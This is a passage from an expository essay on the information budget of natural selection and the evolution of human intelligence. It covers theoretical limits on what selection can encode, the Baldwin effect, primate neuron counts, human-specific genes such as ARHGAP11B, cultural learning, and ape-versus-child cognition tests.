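Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, put the measurements into one framework by asking how differently a population would have evolved without selection:

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂[ψ(u)/φ(u)]

The sum is over all possible outcomes u, each of which has probability ψ(u) with selection and φ(u) without it. Suppose the four DNA letters would be equally likely at some position without selection. If selection always puts the same letter there, D is two bits. If selection doesn't change the probabilities, D is zero.

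The outcome can be the mix of genotypes in the population, the genotype of one individual, or a trait such as height. Information about the trait can't exceed information about the genotype, because anything selection specifies about the trait has to be encoded in the genes. Some genetic information may not affect the trait, since many DNA sequences can produce the same result. Information about the genotype also can't exceed information about the population.

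They then proved a limit on the gain at the population level, which also limits what selection can build up in genes and traits over many generations:

Gain per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies between individuals, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 where selection acts on both parents. The factor N makes this limit far higher than the older ones, because selection biases the choice of every parent in every generation, and there are many such choices in a large population.

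Selection gets close to this limit only when it is weak. If only carriers of a new variant reproduce, the variant takes over in one generation, but the cost of selection is as high as it can be, and the population gains one bit per unit of cost. With very weak selection it can gain up to N bits per unit. Most of the cost of strong selection goes into making the variant spread faster, which doesn't change where the population ends up. Kimura's and Worden's models left out chance, which Hledík and colleagues say is why the resulting limits were so strict.

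One of their simulations shows that selection can spread information thinly across many genes. Each of the 40 individuals in the population had 1,000 genes, each gene had a better and a worse version, and the trait was the number of better versions an individual carried. Selection on each gene was weak and supplied only 0.088 bits, about enough to raise the better version's chances from a half to two-thirds. The total for the trait was 88 bits.

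The estimate that only about a tenth of the human genome matters comes from methods that would mostly miss information stored this way, so the rest of the genome may contain more information than it appears to. But DNA under clear selection probably holds less than two bits per letter, because other sequences would often work just as well.

### Keeping what is written

Mutation continually erases information, so some selection is needed to preserve what is already there. According to an older argument, a species can maintain only about 1/μ meaningful letters of DNA, where μ is the chance of a mutation per letter per generation. In humans μ is around 10⁻⁸, which allows about 100 million letters. Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore concluded in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) that meaningful human DNA must fit into 25 megabytes. In an addendum, he reported that a simple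 simulation of a sexual population failed to match this result. When Wei Dai rewrote the program, the information the population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which might allow the whole genome to be meaningful.

Hledík and colleagues reached a similar conclusion mathematically. With sex and weak selection, the information a population can maintain per unit of selection cost is close to N/μ, far more than the genome could hold. They don't settle how much any real species maintains, since linked genes interfere with one another and strong selection is costly. But the need to repair mutations no longer seems to set a tight limit on what humans could have inherited.

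### The budget since the chimpanzee split

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 to 7 million years ago, or roughly 250,000 generations at 25 years each. Haldane's figure of one replacement every 300 generations would allow only about 830 replacements in that time. The other rates give totals in bits, which can be compared with the human genome's capacity of six billion bits.

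| Basis of the estimate | Bits per generation | Bits in 250,000 generations | Share of the genome's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura's rate | 0.29 | 72,500 | 0.001% |
| Worden's limit, with four offspring per pair | 1 | 250,000 | 0.004% |
| An example from Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 150 million | 2.5% |
| MacKay's model with sex | about 77,000 | 19 billion | over 100% |

The rate in the last line is impossible as a long-run average. At that rate, MacKay's imaginary genome would have nearly all its bits set correctly after about 77,000 generations, and the gains would stop. The 600 bits come from an effective population of 10,000 and a small amount of fitness variation (C = 0.03). Hledík and colleagues chose these numbers to show that selection could in theory fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, but they say this is unlikely to have happened. Some selection was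 surely strong, and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains.

One bit per generation is a reasonable low estimate, and 600 is a generous high one. The low estimate gives 31 kilobytes, or about 5,000 words of plain text, for all the differences that selection built between humans and the common ancestor, in feet, skin and digestion as well as brains. An inborn vocabulary of 50,000 words would take nearly 13 times those 31 kilobytes, though it would fit easily in the functional genome as a whole. The high estimate gives 19 megabytes, which would easily hold the vocabulary. So the claim that selection had no time to write detailed knowledge into the human brain depends on the low rate, which rests on assumptions that sexual species don't meet.

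Both estimates imply that most of the design is old. Worden allows the brain a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations of animal life, or ten million bits in total. He concludes that humans share about 99 percent of their brain design with other primates. If anything, that figure is too low. He counts the two million years in which the human brain grew fastest as 10,000 generations, which would make each one 200 years long. The true number is nearer 80,000. At a tenth of a bit each, those generations supply 8,000 bits, less than 0.1 percent of the ten million.

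However, the share of bits a genetic instruction takes up doesn't measure how much it contributes to ability. An instruction to keep producing neurons for longer might take only a few bits, but it could change what an animal can do far more than a thousand bits specifying the shape of the ear.

Worden also uses the limit to argue against a proposal by Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues that grammar rests on one mental operation, "merge", which arose in a single event within the last 200,000 years. If merge needed 24 bits of new design, the chance that at least one of about 8,000 people would have them by luck is about 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴, or one in 2,000. Worden says an account can safely be dismissed if it needs an event with odds below one in a billion, but this event is far more likely than that. If merge needed fewer bits, Worden's only objection is that this would be remarkably little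 new design. The argument counts against a large innovation arriving all at once, but not against a small addition to abilities that apes already had.

### A designer without a plan

Natural selection can't plan how to use 31 kilobytes as an engineer would. It favours variants that leave more descendants now, and a variant gets no advantage today from being useful in a thousand generations. Every intermediate form also has to survive and breed. That still leaves some indirect routes, because small populations can drift through slightly worse designs, and a spare copy of a gene can change while the original keeps working.

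In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the French biologist François Jacob wrote that natural selection works more like a tinkerer, who makes something workable out of whatever is lying around, than like an engineer, who has a plan and materials made for the purpose. In his example, the lung began as a piece of a fish's gullet. He thought the human brain evolved the same way, with a large neocortex added to older systems for emotion and bodily control, and compared it to a jet engine fitted to an old horse cart.

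The brain example is out of date in one respect. Other vertebrates also have a pallium, the region of the embryonic brain that gives rise to the cortex in mammals, so the neocortex is an old part that mammals rebuilt rather than a new addition. Rebuilding an old part is still tinkering, and the budget helps to explain why tinkering is so common. Copying, enlarging or redirecting something that already works takes far fewer bits than specifying something new.

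Natural selection works through small changes, so it has difficulty producing designs that are useless until every part is in place. If 20 yes-or-no settings all have to be right, and getting 19 right is no better than getting none right, selection can't favor the steps in between.

### How learning can guide the search

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated this problem in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations was useful. A gene could fix its connection correctly, fix it wrongly, or leave it as a switch for the organism to set during its life. At the start, a quarter of the genes were correct, a quarter were wrong, and half left switches.

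The population was 1,000. Each organism had 1,000 learning trials, and in each trial it set its switches at random. If it hit on the right combination it recognised this and stopped. Its chance of becoming a parent was proportional to:

1 + 19n/1000

Here n is the number of trials the organism had left. An organism that never succeeded scored 1, and one that was right from birth scored 20.

Without learning, a population of 1,000 with random fixed settings would produce the right combination about once in 1,000 generations. Sexual reproduction would then break it up, because the winner's offspring would take half their genes from a parent with many wrong ones. With learning, an organism can find the right combination as long as none of its fixed settings are wrong. At the start, about three in every 1,000 organisms have no wrong settings (0.75²⁰ = 0.3 percent), and about one in six of those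 finds the combination within its 1,000 trials. A success therefore turns up every couple of generations. Organisms with more correct genes have fewer switches left to learn, so they tend to succeed sooner and leave more offspring. This lets selection build up the right combination gradually. In the simulation, wrong settings had almost disappeared within about 20 generations.

No organism in the simulation passed on what it had learned. Selection favoured those that learned faster, which is the Baldwin effect that Shuvaev and colleagues appealed to, proposed by the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin in 1896. Ordinary selection alone produces the effect, though it can look as if acquired habits have become hereditary.

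A large share of the genes were still switches when the simulation ended. Hinton and Nowlan explained that selection was weak near the goal. An organism with three switches left needs eight trials on average, so it scores about 19.85 instead of 20, a disadvantage of less than one percent. Inman Harvey added in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (1993) that chance also played a large part. The whole population soon descends from a few early successes, and any switch those ancestors happened to share spreads along with their correct genes. Without mutation, selection can't bring back the correct version of a gene once the population has lost it.

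The simulation makes learning look more efficient than it is. Twenty generations of 1,000 organisms with 1,000 trials each allow up to 20 million guesses, more than it would take to try all million combinations. Learning helps by replacing deaths with guesses, which do an animal far less harm. The simulation also assumes that the organisms can already recognise success when they find it. The right answer never changes either, and in a changing world selection would have favoured keeping the switches. Learning can even slow selection down, because if every animal learns a skill quickly, those born with a head start gain almost nothing from it.

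Even so, the model shows how selection could produce a brain that mixes fixed wiring and learning within a single skill. Selection fixes the settings that are slow or dangerous to learn, but there is little pressure to fix those that any animal learns quickly.

### Was the search lucky?

We can't tell how hard it was for natural selection to produce human intelligence from the fact that it did so once, because if it had failed on Earth, nobody here would be asking. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss this problem in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), where they examine the argument that engineers should be able to create intelligence because blind evolution did. They point out that even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in 10³⁰, everyone who wondered about it would be living on one of those planets.

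Philosophers disagree about which rule to use when inferring from our own existence how hard intelligence is to evolve. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers that actually exist. On this assumption, if the universe is large enough to contain some observers whether or not intelligence evolves easily, our existence is almost no evidence of how hard it is to evolve. The self-indication assumption adds that people should give more weight to theories on which there are more observers, which favours the view that intelligence evolves easily.

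Intelligence in other lineages avoids much of the difficulty, because humans would exist whether or not crows were clever. New Caledonian crows make tools. Octopuses solve problems and learn from experience with about 500 million neurons, most of them in the arms. Their last common ancestor with humans was probably a small worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. Complex learning evolved separately in the two lineages, so it can't have been a freak event once that ancestor existed.

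Birds are closer relatives, and their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago. Neurons in the bird pallium are mostly arranged in clusters rather than in layers as in the mammalian neocortex, but both process signals from the eyes and ears through similar circuits. Biologists long disagreed about whether the two groups inherited these circuits or evolved them separately. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compared developing brains in chicks, mice and geckos. The neurons in matching parts of the circuits formed in different regions of the embryonic brain, at different times and with different patterns of gene activity, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately.

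A companion paper in the same journal, by Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues, compared cell types and found more mixed results. Birds, mammals and reptiles share most types of inhibitory neuron, which reduce activity in other cells. The excitatory neurons, which pass activity on, have changed much more outside the hippocampus. So selection seems to have produced similar circuits twice, but from many of the same cell types.

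Any luck in producing those parts, or earlier in producing complex cells and the first neurons, would have benefited crows and octopuses as much as humans. Shulman and Bostrom use the timing of events to limit how much luck there could have been. They draw on a model by the physicist Brandon Carter in which intelligence requires n steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than the time T for which a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all n steps happen in time, the average gap between them is about T/(n + 1), however much the steps differ in difficulty. If Earth is habitable for five billion years in all, nine such steps would come about 500 million years apart on average. Complex brains have existed for little more than 500 million years, so a long run of such improbable steps is unlikely to have happened in that period.

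One or two steps in the evolution of human intelligence could still have been improbable. No other living lineage has acquired language or built up science, so the stretch from an ape's abilities to a human's is the one part that convergent evolution has not repeated.

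## What changed between other apes and humans?

Natural selection may have turned an ape's abilities into a human's by giving our ancestors a new kind of brain, or more of the brain that apes already had. Alternatively, the brain may have changed rather little, and culture may account for most of the remaining difference in abilities. These explanations require very different amounts of new design by evolution.

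### A large primate brain

Four men's brains had 86 billion neurons on average, fewer than the 100 billion that textbooks had reported for decades. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, describes asking senior neuroscientists about the textbook figure. Most believed it, but none could name a source. The lower figure comes from a counting method that she and a colleague had already invented. They break down brain tissue until only the cell nuclei are intact, stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, and count the nuclei in small samples. A stain for a protein that most neurons contain distinguishes neurons from other cells.

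Counts from rodents and primates follow different rules. In both groups, brain mass M grows as a power of the number of neurons N:

Rodents: M ∝ N^1.55

Primates other than humans: M ∝ N^1.06

Rodent neurons get larger as they become more numerous, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy. A primate brain with ten times as many is only 11 times as heavy. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and has 3.7 billion neurons, while a capybara's weighs 75 grams and has 1.6 billion. Herculano-Houzel used these rules to predict what a brain of human weight should contain. The cerebellum, in the table below, is the densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

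| Neurons in | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Human brain (counted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

The human brain has only 8 percent fewer neurons than predicted for a primate brain of its size, which is why Herculano-Houzel calls it a scaled-up primate brain. The cortex fits less well. Its 16 billion neurons are more than a third below the predicted number, though she describes them as slightly below expectation. That shortfall counts against the idea that selection packed an unusually large number of neurons into the human cortex.

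Humans have far more neurons than other primates. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives predicted whole-brain totals of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* gives cortical counts of 16.3 billion for humans, about 8 billion for chimpanzees and 1.7 billion for macaques.

The human neuron count is less certain than its wide use suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that because the sample had only four brains, the true average for men could be from 73 to 99 billion. Another team used the same method on five women's brains and found an average of 67 billion. The women were older and their brains were lighter, but nobody has properly explained the gap. Even so, the lowest estimate of the average, 61 billion, is nearly twice the number predicted for a gorilla.

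Showing that the extra neurons explain the extra ability is harder. The African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5 percent of them in the cerebellum. That leaves about six billion for the rest of the brain, so the elephant doesn't contradict the theory that intelligence depends on the number of cortical neurons. Whales might contradict it, because some estimates give them more cortical neurons than humans, although others predict only a few billion, as Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) note in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. Even among primates, the evidence that neuron counts drive cognitive performance is ambiguous, according to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*.

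Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability might rise much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and might jump when a brain passes some threshold. This could be true, but nobody has said in advance where the threshold should be.

### How a few instructions can enlarge a brain

Mammal brains grow in a fairly standard way. *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (Finlay and Darlington, 1995) compared 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores, and found that the size of the whole brain predicted the sizes of its parts very well. The proportions change as brains get bigger. Mammals produce the neurons of different brain regions in much the same order, and the regions that form last grow the most. Finlay and Darlington concluded that selection for almost any ability would probably enlarge the whole brain, except the parts that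 deal with smell.

The order in which brain regions develop matters because the cells that produce neurons multiply by dividing. If development takes longer, the regions that develop late get more rounds of division. One extra round among all the founding cells of the cortex would double their number, and a doubling is roughly the difference between a chimpanzee's cortex and a human's.

The founding cells of the cortex seem to stay in their fast-dividing stage for longer in humans than in chimpanzees or gorillas. Researchers can't study living ape fetuses, so they grow organoids, small pieces of developing brain tissue, from human and ape stem cells. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, describes experiments in which this stage lasted longer in human organoids than in chimpanzee or gorilla ones. More founding cells should produce a wider cortex of the same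 thickness. This matches the adult anatomy, since the human cortex has the same layers and proportions of cell types as the cortex of other great apes.

A general enlargement could still leave some regions larger than expected. The usual candidate is the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats century-old figures that give it nearly 30 percent of the human cortex and 17 percent of the chimpanzee's. But Mariana Gabi and colleagues counted neurons and found that about 8 percent of those in the cortex were prefrontal, in humans and other primates alike, as Neuroscience News reported in *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016). Chad Donahue and colleagues (2018) measured volume and found that the prefrontal share was about 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. These estimates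 depend partly on where anatomists draw the region's boundary, but the nearly twofold difference in the old figures now looks unlikely.

### Two million years of growth

Fossil skulls show that the enlargement happened after the human line separated from the chimpanzee's. The earliest hominins (members of the human line since that split) had brains of about 350 millilitres. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the average reached 1,499 millilitres in *Homo sapiens* towards the end of the Old Stone Age and has since fallen somewhat.

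Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped the skulls into 100,000-year intervals and found that brain volume changed little between 3.2 and 2.0 million years ago. It then rose until 1.5 million years ago, levelled off until about 700,000 years ago, and rose again until about 10,000 years ago.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, describe a steadier process. They analysed 285 fossil skulls with a statistical model that separated changes within a species from differences between species and allowed for body mass. Relative brain size rose within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. Gingerich used absolute volume, which may explain some of the disagreement. Either way, the growth took tens of thousands of generations.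 Gingerich also found that the typical rate of change from one generation to the next was almost identical to the rate biologists observe in living populations, so no special mechanism is needed to explain the growth.

Even if a brain is easy to enlarge, a larger one needs more energy, and Herculano-Houzel argues that other apes could not get enough food to supply it. At about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, a human brain uses about 516, and roughly 360 of these go to neurons that an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain would not have had. She suggests that cooking made the extra energy available. Cooking may have come too late to explain the first burst of growth, because the oldest widely accepted traces of fire at a site where hominins lived are only about a million years old. Even so, other apes may have lacked the calories for a larger brain rather than the design for one.

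Two late hominin species suggest that brain volume is not a reliable guide to ability. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 millilitres, and *Homo naledi*, in South Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 millilitres. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits *floresiensis* with sophisticated tools. If that is right, a brain no larger than a great ape's could support toolmaking that no living ape has matched, presumably because something other than its size had changed.

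### Changed letters and copied genes

The familiar figure of about one percent for the difference between human and chimpanzee DNA counts only single-letter differences in stretches that line up. There are more than 35 million of these differences. Lancaster adds over 90 million letters of insertions, deletions and other rearrangements, which brings the total to about 4 percent. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) sequenced six ape species almost without gaps and found that between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match between species.

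Much of the 12.5 percent that doesn't match consists of repeats around the middles and ends of chromosomes, and some fails to match only because software aligns repeats badly. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much new DNA humans needed. Estimates from the new genomes date the split between humans and chimpanzees to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. That is slightly later than the usual estimate, but it hardly changes the number of generations over which selection could act.

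To find the differences that matter, geneticists often look for DNA that changed unusually fast. They have identified thousands of human accelerated regions, which are stretches that stayed nearly the same in other species for millions of years and then changed a lot in humans. Yoo and colleagues searched more broadly for the regions that had diverged most on the human branch, whether or not they had been stable before, and found 3,268. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* refines the list by adding more human genomes, which helps exclude places where living people differ.

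Many of these regions may have nothing to do with the brain, since selection also acts strongly on sperm and the immune system. One way to test a region is to put its human and chimpanzee versions into cultured cells and measure how strongly each switches on a marker gene. Lancaster reports that the two versions differed in activity for 30 to 60 percent of the tested regions, but she expects only a very small percentage to matter for the human brain. One region that might matter is a switch near *FZD8*, a gene that affects cell division. Mice in which the human version of the switch drove extra *FZD8* activity had more dividing cells in the developing brain and a slightly larger cortex.

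Copied genes have given clearer results. *ARHGAP11B* is a partial copy of an older gene and arose after the human and chimpanzee lines split. According to *The Gliocentric Brain*, it gained its effect on the brain when a single letter of its DNA changed from C to G. Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct groups of humans, also had the gene. It acts on basal progenitors, dividing cells that produce many of the neurons in the cortex.

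*Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports that adding the gene ARHGAP11B to chimpanzee organoids doubled the number of basal progenitors, and that blocking its action in human organoids cut the number to the chimpanzee level. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) put the gene into ferrets, which then produced neurons for longer and ended up with more of them in the upper layers of the cortex. Marmoset fetuses with the gene had folded brains at day 101 of pregnancy, when marmoset brains are normally smooth.

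*The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* objects that genes like *ARHGAP11B* may not be essential. The chimpanzee cortex has nearly five times as many neurons as the macaque's, and no human-specific gene can have contributed to that increase. This is a good reason not to call *ARHGAP11B* the gene that made us human. It also suggests that enlarging a primate cortex is easy enough for selection to have done it in several ways.

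The evidence for *NOTCH2NL* is similar. Humans have three working copies, whereas other apes have only a non-working version. Increasing the gene's activity in developing mouse cortex, or in human progenitor cells, produced more progenitors. When researchers disabled two of the copies in human organoids, the progenitors turned into neurons too early. Of people missing the stretch of chromosome 1 that contains these genes, 72 percent have an unusually small head, and of those with an extra copy of it, 42 percent have an unusually large one. But the stretch contains other genes that could contribute to these differences.

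*SRGAP2C*, an incomplete copy of another gene, affects the connections between neurons. Its protein blocks the protein made by the original gene. In 2012 Cécile Charrier, Franck Polleux and colleagues made mouse neurons produce the *SRGAP2C* protein. The neurons' spines, the tiny bumps where most excitatory synapses form, matured more slowly and became more numerous. Ewoud Schmidt, Polleux and colleagues (2021) then bred mice whose cortical neurons made the protein. These neurons received more connections from elsewhere in the cortex, and the mice were better at learning to tell textures apart. This is rare evidence that a human-specific gene can improve learning as well as change anatomy, though the task was much simpler than using language.

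The genes in these experiments made existing cells divide more, mature more slowly or connect more widely. None of the experiments produced a new brain region or a new kind of neuron.

### Changes other than size

Researchers have mostly failed to find types of neuron that only humans have. Von Economo neurons, which are large and spindle-shaped, once seemed unique to humans, but researchers later found them in other mammals. Rosehip neurons, discovered more recently, may still be unique to humans, but Lancaster notes that mice are the only other animals researchers have checked.

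Shared kinds of neuron can still differ in form and behaviour. Lancaster reports that human cortical neurons have longer and more branched dendrites, the fibres that receive signals, than chimpanzee neurons in every cortical area compared so far. They also have four times as many spines. Since the human cortex has twice as many neurons, it would have about eight times as many spines in total, so counting neurons may greatly understate the difference between the species. Human neurons may also differ electrically. Lou Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues (2021) recorded from one type of cortical neuron in ten mammals and found fewer ion channels, the pores that carry electrical current, in human neurons than their size predicted. They didn't test any apes, so this may not be unique to humans.

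Human brains also take longer to mature. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the human brain's size mainly to fast fetal brain growth continuing into infancy, through changes in how a few regulators work. Daniel Miller and colleagues found in 2012 that chimpanzees finish coating the fibres of the cortex with myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals, at around sexual maturity, while humans continue past adolescence. A change in timing can therefore make a brain larger and leave it adjustable for longer, while a child is learning from other people.

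Language is the best candidate for a more specific change. Other primates have counterparts of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the regions of cortex most closely associated with language. But James Rilling and colleagues (2008) scanned the brains of humans, chimpanzees and macaques and found that the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres linking the frontal and temporal lobes, extended much more strongly into the temporal lobe in humans. This difference in wiring is important, but it enlarges and extends a connection that other primates appear to have.

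Some of the genetic evidence concerns speech. Yoo and colleagues found fast-evolving DNA in *ADCYAP1*, a gene that is less active in certain motor neurons of the human cortex than in the same neurons of macaques. Songbirds, which learn their songs, show a similar reduction in neurons that do a comparable job. *FOXP2* became famous because a mutation in it disrupted speech in a large family. It is less distinctive than it once seemed, since humans share its pattern of activity in cortical neurons with other primates. Researchers have not traced grammar to any human-specific gene.

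### What other people supply

In the 1840s, Sir John Franklin's naval expedition became trapped in the ice near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and the entire crew died. Inuit had lived in the region for centuries. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) to argue that people survive mainly through know-how passed down from earlier generations rather than individual cleverness. The sailors had ordinary human brains and plenty of motivation, but they didn't know how to hunt seals through the ice or make suitable clothing, and they couldn't invent these skills in time.

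This kind of culture is cumulative: each generation learns by imitation and teaching, improves a few things and passes the result on, until the techniques are too complex for one person to have invented. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes how culture might also have driven the growth of the brain. Larger brains can learn more from other people, and they become more useful as there is more to learn. The main rival is the Machiavellian hypothesis, in which larger brains were favored because they helped individuals outwit other members of their group. Both explanations involve a feedback loop that speeds up, which fits the acceleration that Püschel and colleagues found, but we can't distinguish between them from the skulls.

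Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than Bornean ones, so they have had more chances to learn from each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in zoos, where conditions were similar, and found that the Sumatrans solved problems better, as the cultural hypothesis predicts. But this is a single pair of species, and they also differ in other ways. For example, the Sumatrans were more cautious and less rough with objects, which may have helped them.

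The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further than Henrich, arguing in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that culture supplies ways of thinking as well as things to think about. Reading shows this can happen, since literate people have a patch of cortex that responds especially to written words. She believes imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds also develop through social learning. A baby could learn to imitate, for instance, by linking the sight of an action to the feeling of performing it, perhaps when adults copy what the baby does. In her account, natural selection gave humans a more tolerant temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and stronger general powers of learning and memory.

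A new sign language in Nicaragua provides some support for Heyes's view. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) studied deaf adults who had grown up when the language had few signs for mental states. These adults did worse than younger signers at predicting what a person with a false belief would do, and improved after they learned more of these signs. But *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes chimpanzees that looked towards the place where someone wrongly believed an object to be, though nobody had taught them to talk about beliefs. Learning the signs may therefore have improved an ability that other apes have in a simpler form. Heyes could reply that the chimpanzees were responding to simpler cues.

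### Toddlers against apes

Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues tested the cultural explanation in 2007 by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* ranks the study among the most comprehensive of its kind. Ten tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward as its container moved, judging which of two amounts was larger and choosing a working tool. Six were social, such as copying a solution, using a pointing gesture to find a reward and following another person's gaze.

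| Group | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised social skills, which appear early and let children learn what their group knows. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task, not only the social ones.

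The comparison was unequal, however. The experimenters were human, so the apes had to read the social signals of another species. Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the children had a parent with them while the apes were on the other side of a barrier. The children had also spent two and a half years among people who pointed at things and talked to them. The children's social scores might therefore reflect inborn skills, as Herrmann and colleagues believe, or skills they had already learned, as Heyes would expect.

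The battery may also miss important differences. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as apes. Researchers who adapted it for ravens found much the same. Either monkeys, ravens and chimpanzees differ little in these skills, or the tasks are too easy or too noisy to show the differences. The tasks can't be entirely insensitive, because when Herrmann and colleagues used a similar set in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, chimpanzees did better on those involving tools and bonobos did better on some social ones.

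Age also limits the comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers whose brains still had years of development ahead, so we can infer little about adults from their similar scores on the physical tasks. But the scores do make it less plausible that human intelligence is simply a matter of having more neurons. Nearly all the neurons of the cortex are in place at birth, so the toddlers already had about twice as many as the chimpanzees and still did no better on those tasks. Any advantage the extra neurons give there must take time and experience to appear.

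The finding about copying seems more reliable than the overall scores. According to *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, great apes watching someone use a tool seem to attend mainly to the result, while children also copy the actions. Copying wastes effort when some of the actions do nothing, but it lets a child learn a technique without understanding why it works. Most of the children in this research come from industrialised Western societies, so it is unclear how typical their behaviour is.

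### How far the causes can be separated

An ape raised in a human home is exposed to much of the same culture as a child but has different genes. In the 1940s and 1950s, Keith and Catherine Hayes brought up a chimpanzee called Viki as if she were their daughter and trained her to speak. She learned to say about four words. Later projects used signs or symbols, which avoid the limits of an ape's vocal tract, and the apes learned far more. But Lancaster notes that none has produced sentences with one statement embedded in another. So culture can't account for the whole difference between apes and humans, and some genetic change made humans able to absorb it.

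More recently, human culture has changed while brains barely have. Farming, writing and science all arose within roughly the last 12,000 years, when average brain size was falling slightly. People 50,000 years ago had brains at least as large as ours, so the gap between their technology and ours comes mostly from what later generations learned and passed on.

Separating scale from design is much harder, because the same mutation can change both. A longer period of neuron production adds most to the upper layers of the cortex, which connect its areas to each other, so enlarging the brain also rewires it. Culture makes the separation harder still by changing which mutations selection favours. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* describes brain evolution as a set of nested cycles that reinforce each other. If that is right, each cause may not explain a definite percentage of human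 intelligence.

The amount of new design each would need is easier to estimate. Enlarging the brain might take only a few changes to the timing of cell division. Adjusting neurons and connections would take more, but probably not much. Even on the generous assumption that all 3,268 of the fast-evolving regions affected the brain and each held ten bits of useful new information, the total would be about 4 kilobytes. That is well below the low estimate of 31 kilobytes for everything selection could have added since the split from chimpanzees. Culture stores its content outside the genome, so selection would have had to supply only the ability and inclination to learn from others.

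The evidence therefore suggests that selection enlarged an old brain design, slowed its development and rewired parts of it, and that culture then supplied the knowledge. This conclusion is least certain for language, because no other ape has acquired grammar, even with intensive teaching, and nobody knows whether a larger ape brain with better connections between its existing areas could learn it.

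## What can animals and newborn humans do before experience teaches them?

If natural selection built abilities directly into brains, animals should show them before they have had any chance to learn. Zador believes most animal behaviour fits this description. He points out that a colt walks within hours of birth and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches, which leaves little time for any learning algorithm to work.

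Early behaviour is easy to misread, though, and each case raises three questions. Can other laboratories reproduce the behaviour? Is it unlearned, given that animals can learn in the egg or the womb? Which part of the brain produces it? The last question matters for human intelligence because an animal could have inborn reflexes in its brainstem even if its cortex starts with no knowledge.

### Burrows without lessons

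All North American deer mice dig with the same rhythmic movements of the head and limbs, but each species makes a burrow of a particular size and shape, as *Behavioral genetics and genomics* describes. *Peromyscus maniculatus*, the common deer mouse, digs a short tunnel to a nest. Its close relative *Peromyscus polionotus*, the oldfield mouse, lives in open country and digs a burrow that can be more than a metre long. This burrow has an entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that stops just below the surface, where the mouse can break out in an emergency.

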